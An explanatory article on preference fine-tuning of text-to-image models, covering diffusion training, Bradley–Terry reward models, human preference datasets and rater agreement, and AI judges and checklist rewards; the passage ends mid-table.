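# Preference-based fine-tuning of image generators with human and AI feedback

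## What does preference fine-tuning change in an image model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training image generators, the models that turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers take a generator that already makes plausible images, gather judgements about which of its images are better, and adjust it to produce images like the better ones more often. The judgements can come from people, from AI models standing in for people, or from narrow automatic checks, such as a program that counts objects. The technique came from language models, which still get nearly all the attention. In *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that only 2% of the alignment studies they counted in July 2025 dealt with diffusion models, the family that includes most image generators.

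Preference fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, which changes how likely it is to produce each possible image for a given prompt. It usually adds no new parts to the network, and the procedure for making images stays the same.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a captioned image and blend it with random noise:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

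Here a runs from almost 1 (a nearly clean image) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the added noise. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of the training error as the squared difference between the predicted and the true noise, averaged over images and noise levels.

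Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts from pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which the network predicts the noise and the sampler removes part of it. Early steps determine the coarse layout, and later steps fill in the detail. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models. In their common form, the blend of image and noise follows a straight line, (1 − t) · image + t · noise, and the network predicts the velocity, which is noise minus image. The sampler follows this velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image, as Zhang and Liu (2026) note in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*. All variation among images for one prompt then comes from the starting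 noise, which practitioners call the seed.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, whose output the network reads at every step. That alone tends to give a loose match, so most samplers add guidance. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + w · (with − without)

A weight w of 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged. Higher weights make images follow the prompt more closely, usually with less variety. Zhang and Liu used a weight of 4.5 and 25 denoising steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

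Autoregressive image models represent an image as a sequence of discrete tokens and predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts words. The probability of a whole image is the product of these token probabilities, which is easy to compute. For a diffusion model, calculating the image's probability takes a lot of computation, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Much of the work of adapting preference methods from language to images goes into avoiding that calculation.

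### What pretraining leaves out

The pretraining error measures how well the network removes noise from images gathered from the web. A generator that did this perfectly would reproduce the web's mix of images for each caption, including bad photographs and images with careless captions. Someone who types "four tigers in a field" wants four tigers, and probably a picture worth looking at, but the pretraining error doesn't specifically reward either. Liu and colleagues describe the typical result as technically plausible images that miss an artistic nuance or part of a complex description.

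Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the same prediction error on a smaller, selected set of images and captions. This raises the average quality of what the generator imitates but supplies only examples to copy. Preference fine-tuning typically comes next and adds judgements on the generator's own output, including images to move away from. *Lens* (2026), a technical report on an efficiently trained generator, describes the field's history in the same order, with early work relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning and recent work turning to preferences and reinforcement learning. According to Liu and colleagues, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 already included a preference stage.

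### Turning comparisons into numbers

A rater who picks image A over image B has not given either a grade. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing link. It assumes that each image x has a score r(x) for its prompt, and that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. A reward model is a network that developers fit to many choices between images so that it can score images nobody has rated.

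Researchers also use comparisons to grade the finished generator. Its win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its image to another model's image for the same prompt, so 50% means no difference. This rate holds only for that opponent, those prompts and that judge. To rank many models at once, leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same formula in different units. On the usual scale, a model that leads by d points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, so a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%.

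In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained two strong open models further and entered them on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two images without knowing which model made which. FLUX.2-dev rose 69 points, from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original version. Ideogram-4 gained 19.5 points, which corresponds to about 53% of votes, and took first place among open models.

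The measured gain also depends on the judge. The best FLUX version trained with the team's own reward model had a win rate of 66% over the original when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged, and 57% when GPT-5.4 did. Part of that gap may come from selection, since the team used Gemini's judgments on the same prompts to choose which checkpoints to report. The human votes are better evidence, but they only show a gain among Arena's voters. Ban and colleagues work at the company behind Arena, and they fitted their reward model to about 5 million earlier Arena votes.

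### The objective and its solution

Most preference methods aim, openly or in effect, at one objective. For each prompt, the generator should maximise

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the generator in training and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over images that the generator now makes, of log(p(x) / p₀(x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator puts more of its probability on images that the reference model rarely makes. The number β sets the price of that movement.

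If p could be any distribution at all, the best one has a simple form:

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

An image's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divided by Z, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023), a paper on language models, gives the proof. Solving the formula for p₀ and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and the distribution just given. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when p equals that distribution. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the distribution, because Z cancels it. This is useful because Bradley–Terry scores are determined only up to such a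 constant. Reinforcement learning methods approach this solution by sampling and scoring images, while DPO uses the formula to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Suppose the prompt is "two green dogs" and the generator makes three kinds of image.

| Image | Reward | Reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
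| Two dogs, wrong colour | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Two green dogs | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the bonuses are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the original probabilities by these bonuses gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the bonuses, which raises the correct image's share of the output from just over half to four fifths. The average reward rises from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.76 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.32 and then 0.92. The share of images with two dogs of the wrong colour falls despite their positive reward, because it depends on their reward relative to the alternatives.

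Lai and colleagues describe the same trade-off for diffusion models in general. A small β brings higher reward but less diversity and a greater risk of reward hacking, where the score rises without the quality it is meant to measure. A large β keeps the generator close to where it started. On this account, training reweights the images the model can already produce, so an image with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for any β.

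### An early complete example

In February 2023, Lee, Liu and colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, applied the whole sequence to Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They focused on getting the model to show objects in the requested number, colour and setting. They built about 2,700 prompts by combining words for these with everyday objects ("two green dogs on the table") and generated 27,528 images.

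Labellers saw three images for a prompt at a time and marked each one good or bad by whether it matched the prompt, or skipped it. Lee and colleagues thought these labels sufficient without comparisons between images because such simple prompts leave little room for taste, but they recommended rankings for artistic or open-ended requests. Labellers also found the generator weak at counting, marking only 34.4% of images for counting prompts as good, compared with 70.4% for colour prompts.

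The reward model was a small network on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. It learned to predict the label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. It was also trained to pick out the true prompt for a good image from altered versions, such as "blue dog" in place of "red dog". On prompts with objects absent from the labeled data, its scores agreed with raters' preferences about 80% of the time, more often than CLIP's own similarity score did.

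In the last stage, the team trained the generator to reproduce its own earlier images, weighting each by its reward, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. In a diffusion model, this means multiplying the ordinary noise-prediction error by the reward, so an image scored near 1 has almost its full effect on training and one scored near 0 has almost none. To keep the generator from drifting too far from the original model, the team used a second loss term that continued training it on 625,000 ordinary web images, rather than a KL penalty.

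Nine raters per query then compared sets of images from the old and new models on 120 prompts, half of which included objects that the labels had not covered. In 50% of queries, at least seven of the nine raters judged that the new model's images matched the prompt better. Such results are easy to misread because the win rate depends on how ties are treated. For counting prompts with familiar objects, the new model won 69.4% of judgements, lost 11.7% and tied the rest, so its win rate is 79% if a tie counts as half a win and 86% if ties are excluded.

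Fine-tuning lowered image quality, though how much depends on the measure. By the seven-vote standard, the original model led on quality, 15% to 10%. Individual judgements on familiar prompts leaned towards the fine-tuned model but varied very widely. FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images on which lower is better, showed the decline more clearly. It rose from 13.97 to 16.76 while the average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.79. Without the web images, FID reached 21.02 at the same reward, and with the labelled images alone it reached 26.59. The anchor therefore prevented much of the damage with no measured loss of reward. Some outputs were oversaturated, repeated an object or varied less for the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspected that the labels were partly to blame, because they had asked raters mainly about the match with the prompt, and the raters had approved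 many garish images.

### Does training only reweight?

Lee and colleagues also drew 16 images per prompt from the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. This improved prompt match nearly as much as fine-tuning had, winning at least seven of nine votes in 46% of queries, and did not reduce quality. Much of the gain from fine-tuning was evidently available from the original model by generating more images and selecting among them. In a direct comparison of the two methods, the fine-tuned model did better on prompt match (20% to 10% by the seven-vote standard) but much worse on quality (3% to 20%).

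Zhang and Liu studied the same question in a much stronger generator. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version fine-tuned by Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using an object detector's output as the reward. This reward is verifiable and not a human preference, but the objective has the same form. They tested both models on the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark of objects, counts, colours and positions, and measured how often at least one of several images matched the prompt.

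For four of GenEval's six skills (single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours), the result fits the reweighting account. One image from the trained model matched the best of 4 to 10 from the original, and the share of prompts solvable within 32 tries barely changed. The result for spatial relations does not fit this account. The original model placed objects as asked in 16% of its images, and the trained model did so in 94%. On 31 spatial prompts, the original failed all 32 tries, while the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. Even the best of 128 images from the original did not match one from the trained model. The result for the sixth skill, giving each of two objects its own colour, fell in between.

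None of this contradicts the formula. No success in 128 tries puts the success rate below about 2.3%, not at zero, and an outcome with a 1% chance reaches 90% once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 6.8 times β. But a typical batch of images for such a prompt contained no correct image to reinforce, so the training signal must be explained some other way. Zhang and Liu attribute it to the use of one network for all prompts. In their account, words like "left of" had little effect on how the original model arranged objects, and reinforcing successes on easier prompts corrected that fault for the harder ones too. This is plausible and their predictions held up, but they did not measure the overlap between prompts directly. They studied one base model and one algorithm, and the detector that supplied the reward also graded the results, with no human check. "Reweighting" is therefore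 a fair description of the goal of training, but a less complete description of how a network with shared weights reaches it.

A small case from the same study shows the reference model's influence. When asked for "a purple bear", the original generator draws a purple toy, which the detector rejects. The version trained with a KL penalty still drew the toy. A version trained without the penalty drew the animal every time, but it gave every image the same pale background. Its success rate on ten other prompts also fell by more than ten points, compared with a one-point drop for the version trained with the penalty.

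Variety shrank even with the penalty. The average distance between images for the same prompt, measured on features from a vision model, fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Some of this loss is harmless, because the model now made fewer wrong images, which differ from one another in many ways. The loss was largest for spatial relations, where the newly correct images tended to share the same layout.

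## How do people's choices between images become a score?

Most reward models for images learn from many thousands of human choices. For each choice, a person looks at images made for the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers decide beforehand where the prompts come from, which generators make the images, who judges them and by what rule.

### Prompts, images and raters

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. An algorithm picked 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images from the same collection. Raters from an annotation company spent two months producing 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. Applicants first took a test, and the team rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other raters.

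*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web app instead. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user compares again. The person who wanted the picture therefore judges the images, rather than a hired rater.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found two biases in such data. Nearly all the images came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, and users' prompts were full of style words (about 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name one artist, Greg Rutkowski). For their dataset, HPDv2, they used images from nine generators plus real photographs, and had ChatGPT rewrite each DiffusionDB prompt as one plain sentence. The rewriting makes prompts easier to judge but removes part of the request. For example, a prompt for the goddess Isis as a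 Renaissance oil painting lost all mention of the style.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended this dataset in *HPSv3*, adding images from newer generators, 57,759 high-quality photographs and the recorded choices of people using Midjourney, a commercial generator. They also tested their hired raters more formally. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, and each candidate then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A candidate who guessed would pass about 0.6% of the time, and one who agreed with the artists on 80% of pairs would pass only about 63% of the time, so the test selects for artists' taste as well as attention.

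### The instructions

Wu and colleagues gave their raters a written guide that puts image quality ahead of matching the prompt. If one image is more attractive and better made, or the other is badly distorted or blurred, raters should choose the better-made image even when the other matches the prompt more closely. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guide ranks an image with elf ears instead of horns above one that is malformed and blurry. Raters should decide by the prompt only when the images are about equally appealing.

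The ImageReward guide is similar but less strict. Raters should usually put realism and harmlessness before agreement with the prompt, unless one image clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other respects. Ma and colleagues asked raters for an overall judgement of detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned them not to consider only the match with the prompt. Pick-a-Pic users simply chose the image they preferred.

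A label records only which image won, so a network that predicts labels well also reproduces the criteria people used to choose. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which scores images without reading the prompt, provides some evidence of this. It agrees with 76.8% of the human choices in HPDv2, more than ImageReward does (74.0%), but does no better than random guessing on Pick-a-Pic. The instructions given to labelers probably explain part of the difference, but HPDv2's test set also includes images from some weak generators, whose faults are obvious without the prompt. Either way, a high score on HPDv2 is poor evidence that a reward model can check an image against details of the prompt, such as whether it shows four tigers or five.

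### From a choice to a loss

The reward model r scores each image for its prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two images' scores to predict which one a person will choose. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that this assumes a preference depends only on the quality of each image and not on how the two interact. This assumption allows the finished model to score an image by itself. A pairwise reward model does not make this assumption, but it always needs a second image for comparison.

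For a winner w and a loser l, the training loss is

loss = −log P(w preferred to l) = log(1 + exp(r(l) − r(w)))

Suppose an untrained model gives the winner 0.4 and the loser 1.0. The gap is −0.6, so the predicted chance of the choice the rater made is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)) = 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, each with a strength of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If a training step moves each score by half that amount, the winner has 0.72 and the loser 0.68. The predicted chance rises to 0.51 and the loss falls to 0.67. If the winner had already led by 3, the push would have been only 0.05, so training focuses on the pairs the model gets wrong. In practice, the step changes the network's weights, which also changes the scores of many other images.

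Teams handle ties differently. ImageReward's raters sorted images into five slots, with at most two images per slot, and images in the same slot gave no comparison, so a set of nine images yields at most 32 of the 36 possible pairs. Kirstain and colleagues kept ties and gave each image in a tied pair a target probability of one half, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. They had also tried interfaces without a tie button, but found that showing two images with a tie option gave the best agreement and kept users most engaged.

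Disagreement needs no special treatment if several people judge the same pair. When seven of ten prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of log(7/3), or 0.85, which gives A a predicted 70% chance of being preferred. But in HPDv2's training set, only one person ranked each group of four images. Each ranking gives six comparisons with little effort, but they all share that person's taste and mistakes. The model has to learn from rankings of other, similar images that people disagree.

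Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and kept only the pairs with high agreement. They give the cut-off as 90% in one passage and 95% for the pairs used in training. These percentages refer to a confidence score, not the share of votes. For example, a pair on which eight of nine raters agreed has a confidence of 0.98. Filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes honest differences of taste and most of the information about pairs where the choice is close.

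Their model, HPSv3, accounts for the remaining uncertainty by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each score and averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' possible scores. An image that scores 1 point higher than another normally has a 73% chance of being preferred, but this drops to about 68% if each score has a standard deviation of 1. Modeling the uncertainty raised accuracy slightly on the team's own test set, from 76.3% to 76.9%, and more on Pick-a-Pic, from 70.6% to 72.8%.

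### The main datasets and their scores

The accuracies below come from Ma and colleagues, who ran all four reward models on the same held-out human choices.

| | ImageReward (2023) | Pick-a-Pic and PickScore (2023) | HPDv2 and HPSv2 (2023) | HPDv3 and HPSv3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 136,892 pairs, 8,878 prompts | 583,747 training choices, 37,523 prompts | 798,090 choices, 433,760 images | 1.17 million pairs, 1.08 million images |
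| Raters | Hired annotators | 4,375 users of a web app | 57 hired staff, including 7 checkers | 9–19 tested raters per pair, plus Midjourney users |
| Question | Rank 4–9 images, usually realism and harmlessness first | Which do you prefer for your own prompt? | Rank a group of images, quality before prompt match | Which do you prefer, all things considered? |
| Architecture | BLIP, an image-and-text model, with a small scoring network | CLIP | CLIP | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters |
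| Accuracy on ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy on HPDv2 | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy on HPDv3 | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% |

PickScore and HPSv2 have the same architecture and nearly the same loss, but they learned different preferences. Each beats the other on its own test set, PickScore by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 by 3.5 points on HPDv2. HPSv3 leads on all four sets in this comparison, but its training data included parts of Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPDv2, so its lead on those three is not evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar raters.

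On HPDv3, the gain came from both the new data and the larger network. The full model reached 76.9%, compared with 63.5% for CLIP trained under the same conditions and 66.6% for the HPSv3 architecture trained only on HPDv2.

The three older datasets come from the period of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and their images look dated next to current output, but developers still use some of them. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes training diffusion models on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and *FestDPO* (2026) lists the second, with 851,293 pairs, among its datasets. HPSv2 and PickScore also remain targets for optimisation. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) uses each to train a predictor that selects promising starting noise, leaving the generator unchanged, and also checks the results against HPSv3 and ImageReward. Ma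 and colleagues used all four scores as rewards for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a 2025 experiment, but they show only example images from it. The largest set of choices described so far is the 5 million Arena votes behind Ban and colleagues' reward model, about four times the size of HPDv3.

### How often do raters agree?

On 778 of ImageReward's pairs, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers 71.2%. Wu and colleagues found 78.1% agreement on HPDv2's test set. Two smaller studies had three raters judge every pair. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), two raters agreed on 83.8% of the pairs for which neither had declared a tie. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), all three agreed on 73.8% of 160 pairs, or about 82% for any two of them.

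These percentages overstate how consistent the raters are, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.49 in the first of the 2026 studies, counting ties as a third answer, and 0.69 in the second.

Raters' agreement depends heavily on which images they compare. HPDv2's raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The reward model HPSv2 was also more accurate on the first comparison (98.8%) than on the second (72.0%). A reward model can therefore score well on a test set just because the set includes many pairs in which one image is clearly better.

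Disagreement also limits how accurate any score can be, because when two raters choose different images, a score can match only one of them. Two raters disagree on 22% of pairs in HPDv2, so even a perfect score will miss at least 11% of individual choices, which caps its accuracy at 89%. The same calculation gives a cap of about 83% for ImageReward's annotators. ImageReward's accuracy of 65% is well below that, but about as good as using one annotator's choices to predict another's.

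This arithmetic also helps in checking claims that a reward model outperforms people. HPSv2's 83.3% can't be compared directly with the 78.1% agreement between individual raters, because the two figures measure different things. With 6.9% disagreement on the GLIDE pairs, no score could match more than about 97% of individual choices, so HPSv2's 98.8% must be its agreement with the raters' combined ranking. The model's 83.3% should instead be compared with one rater's agreement with that combined ranking, which Wu and colleagues put slightly higher, at 85.0%.

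Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman because human experts scored 68.0%. The result is useful but less dramatic than that word suggests. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt. The scoring rule also gives half a point when either the user or the predictor declares a tie, which raises the score for random guessing to 56.8%, nearly 14 points below PickScore's.

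During fine-tuning, a reward model has to rank several images that one generator made for one prompt, which is the hardest kind of comparison. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three reward models on 500 such pairs from Stable Diffusion XL. Leaving out ties, HPSv2 agreed with people on 55.6% of pairs, ImageReward on 56.5% and PickScore on 57.6%. With so few pairs, the order of the three means little, but all are close to the 50% expected from chance. Such a weak signal can still improve a generator, because random errors average out over many training images. However, the generator can learn to exploit systematic errors, which don't average out.

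It's hard to know how much of the disagreement is carelessness and how much is taste. Wu and colleagues did not record which rater made which choice, so nobody can check whether the same people disagree consistently. Pick-a-Pic keeps anonymous user identifiers, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit separate rewards for 631 users.

### Labels that say more than a choice

Raters can choose between images quickly, taking six and ten seconds on average in two examples from Ma and colleagues. But their choices don't include reasons, and a model fitted to many such choices combines all their reasons into one score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that this makes the score hard to interpret and easy to game, for instance by increasing brightness or saturation.

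One remedy is to ask people to judge several qualities separately. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduces the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which is based on 918,315 choices across four dimensions: aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, detail and overall preference. A single network gives all four scores, using only the words of the prompt that are relevant to each dimension. A developer can then see when an image looks better than the alternative but matches the prompt less well, though this requires more than one judgement per pair. The extra labels did little to improve overall prediction. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MPS scored 83.5% on HPDv2 and 64.3% on HPDv3, close to HPSv2 on both.

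VisionReward breaks the judgement down much further. Xu and colleagues divided image quality into 18 aspects and turned these into 61 yes-or-no questions. They gathered 3 million answers on 48,000 images and trained a vision-language model to answer the questions itself. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w₆₁ · x₆₁

Each x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The team found the weights by fitting a logistic regression to 44,000 ordinary human choices, using the difference between the two images' answers as input. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with a score based on a visible checklist instead of a hidden one. Anyone can see how much each question counts, and a developer can require the winning image to be at least as good as the losing one on every dimension.

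VisionReward needs about 60 answers per image, trained raters, and a guide with more than ten examples for each judgement. It also still needs people's choices between images, because the answers alone don't show how much people care about each fault. Raters gave consistent answers 89.3% of the time, which is much higher than agreement on preferences. Unbalanced answers may explain part of the gap, since two people who nearly always answer yes will usually agree even if they don't look closely. VisionReward reached 81.7% on HPDv2, slightly below HPSv2, and 59.5% on the Stable Diffusion XL pairs, slightly above the others. On this evidence, the checklist makes the score easier to understand but not clearly more accurate.

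Neither method shows where in the image a fault lies. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), raters marked the regions of 18,000 images that looked implausible or did not fit the prompt. They also marked the words in the prompt that were missing from the image or shown incorrectly. A network trained on these marks predicts them for new images. If a hand has six fingers, a low overall score applies to the whole picture, while a marked region allows a second model to repaint just the hand. The researchers used the predictions for such repairs and to select better images for further training. The improvements carried over to Muse, a generator whose images the raters had not seen.

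Marking regions and words takes more work than choosing between two images, and this dataset is far smaller than Pick-a-Pic or HPDv2. No one has yet established that the extra detail is more useful than the additional choices the same budget would buy. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), a study of fine-grained feedback for image generators, treats what feedback to collect and how best to use it as open questions.

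## Can an AI model give the feedback instead of people?

AI models can already do much of the routine checking, such as whether the requested objects are in the picture. They can also choose between two images well enough to be useful, though they make many more mistakes than careful people do. Developers use them mainly because training needs so many judgements. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for at least 1,000 rounds. Each round used 24 images for each of 48 prompts and about 18 yes-or-no questions per image, which required about 21,000 answers.

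Automatic feedback comes in four main kinds: similarity and question-answering scores, vision-language judges, checklist rewards and verifiable rewards.

### Similarity and question-answering scores

CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between the vectors that CLIP produces for an image and its prompt, so it is highest when the two vectors point the same way. It is fast to compute and needs no new labels, but a single vector has to represent the whole prompt. "A red cup and a blue book" and "a blue cup and a red book" contain the same words and tend to get similar vectors. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) notes that CLIPScore often misses such errors. On the benchmark's 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators, CLIPScore agreed with people 51.0% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%.

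VQAScore instead scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Two images that would both get a "yes" can therefore receive different scores, such as 0.95 and 0.70. VQAScore reached 58.3% on the same pairs. However, a single score for a long prompt doesn't show which part of the request failed.

### Vision-language judges

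A vision-language model can also grade an image more broadly. A pointwise judge takes one image and its prompt and returns a score. UnifiedReward is one such judge, and its second version learned from human preference data on image generation, image editing and video. RewardDance also returns a score, but derives it from the probability of particular answer words, much as VQAScore does.

A pairwise judge takes the prompt and two images and picks the better one. In the MMRB2 format, the judge receives written criteria such as faithfulness to the prompt, text rendering and overall quality. It writes its reasoning for each, gives a score from 1 to 6 and names a winner.

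Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for each image, so developers have to convert a judge's pairwise choices into scores. Pref-GRPO, a training method from 2025, compares the images made for one prompt with each other and uses each image's win rate as its reward. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of images. A group of 24 images contains 276 pairs, which requires 552 calls to the judge if it sees each pair in both orders. A pointwise judge, which scores each image separately, needs only 24.

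### Checklist rewards

A checklist splits the prompt into small questions, so the judge doesn't have to assess the whole request at once. Davidsonian Scene Graph, a 2023 evaluation method, also records which questions depend on others. For example, asking whether the cat is red only makes sense if the image contains a cat.

Ban, Xie and colleagues turned this method into a training reward. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro reads each prompt and writes the questions. Each one checks a single detail, and questions about an object's colour or position depend on a question about whether the object exists. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B sees the image and answers the whole list in one call. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. The reward is

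checklist reward = questions answered yes / all questions

The dependency rule seems to help. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, a generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it. Replacing the tailored questions with 15 general ones ("Are the key objects or entities mentioned in the prompt present?") lowered the win rate by nearly as much, 3.4 points.

Most such questions check that something is present. In their work on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, Ban and colleagues added a second list for things that should be absent, such as unrequested objects or a busy background in a minimalist picture. They worded each question so that "yes" means the image complies. But an extra figure on a country road may be a reasonable artistic choice, so this list applies only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts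 and agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a narrow set of requirements. GenEval starts from a structured request that specifies, for example, two objects, their colours and their positions. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds in the image. The program then counts the boxes, classifies the colours and compares the positions. The image passes only if it meets every requirement.

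For lettering, a text-recognition model reads the image and a program compares the result with the requested words. A common formula is

text reward = max(0, 1 − edits needed / letters requested)

If the prompt asks for "HELLO" and the image reads "HELO", one edit corrects the text, so the reward is 0.8. Flow-GRPO, the method used to train the model that Zhang and Liu studied, uses both detector and text-recognition rewards.

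### One prompt through two instruments

For the prompt "three red cups left of a blue book, no text", a checklist might contain six questions about content: Is there a cup? Are there exactly three cups? Are the cups red? Is there a book? Is the book blue? Are the cups to the left of the book? A seventh question, scored separately, is whether the image is free of text. The table shows the results for four possible images, assuming that the judge and the detector make no mistakes.

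| Image | Content questions | Free of text? | Object detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| As requested, but with a title on the book | 6 of 6 | No | Pass |
| Four red cups left of a blue book | 5 of 6 | Yes | Fail |
| Three red cups and no book | 3 of 6 | Yes | Fail |
| As requested, but one cup's handle grows out of the book | 6 of 6 | Yes | Pass |

The object detector misses the title because it detects only cups and books. A text-recognition model would detect the title but might miss squiggles that merely resemble writing. The object detector also doesn't distinguish between the second and third images, although one is much closer to the request. The checklist distinguishes between them, but a generator that always draws four cups still gets 83% of the content reward. Both the detector and the checklist miss the fused handle because no detector category or checklist question covers it.

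Object detectors and AI judges both make mistakes. A detector may count two overlapping cups as one, and a judge may miscount too. When Ban, Xie and colleagues used AI judges to check an image of the god Vishnu that was supposed to have eight arms, two Qwen models accepted the number of arms and Gemini 3 Flash rejected it.

### Preference pairs labelled by AI

An AI model can label preference pairs before training instead of scoring images during it. The 2023 paper that introduced Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for diffusion models, included an early test in which scoring models chose the winner of each pair in place of people. It reported results comparable to training on human choices. Some of those scoring models had learned from human choices, so the process still depended on people, but the test showed that a model could pass on their judgement cheaply.

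VisionPrefer, a 2024 dataset, went further by taking its labels from a general multimodal model. *Emotion-Director* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as having shown that such models can annotate preferences. That conclusion applies to the generators of VisionPrefer's time. On the newer images in MMRB2, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 60.3% of pairs.

Jia and colleagues combined AI labels with human ones. To find pairs of images that differ in emotion, they generated 16 candidates for each of about 80,000 prompts, or nearly 1.3 million images. They automatically scored the images for appearance, match with the prompt and likely human preference, and used an emotion classifier and GPT-4o for a first round of filtering. Eleven experts then scored the emotion in the remaining images. The team kept only the pairs whose winner scored higher on every measure, which left 20,848.

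### How often do judges agree with people?

MMRB2 is the most careful test of this so far. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which generators had made the images. Each AI judge saw every pair in both orders, and both verdicts counted. The figures below are for text-to-image pairs.

| Judge | Images from different generators | Both images from one generator | All 1,000 pairs |
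|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.7% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.6% | 66.8% | 70.5% |
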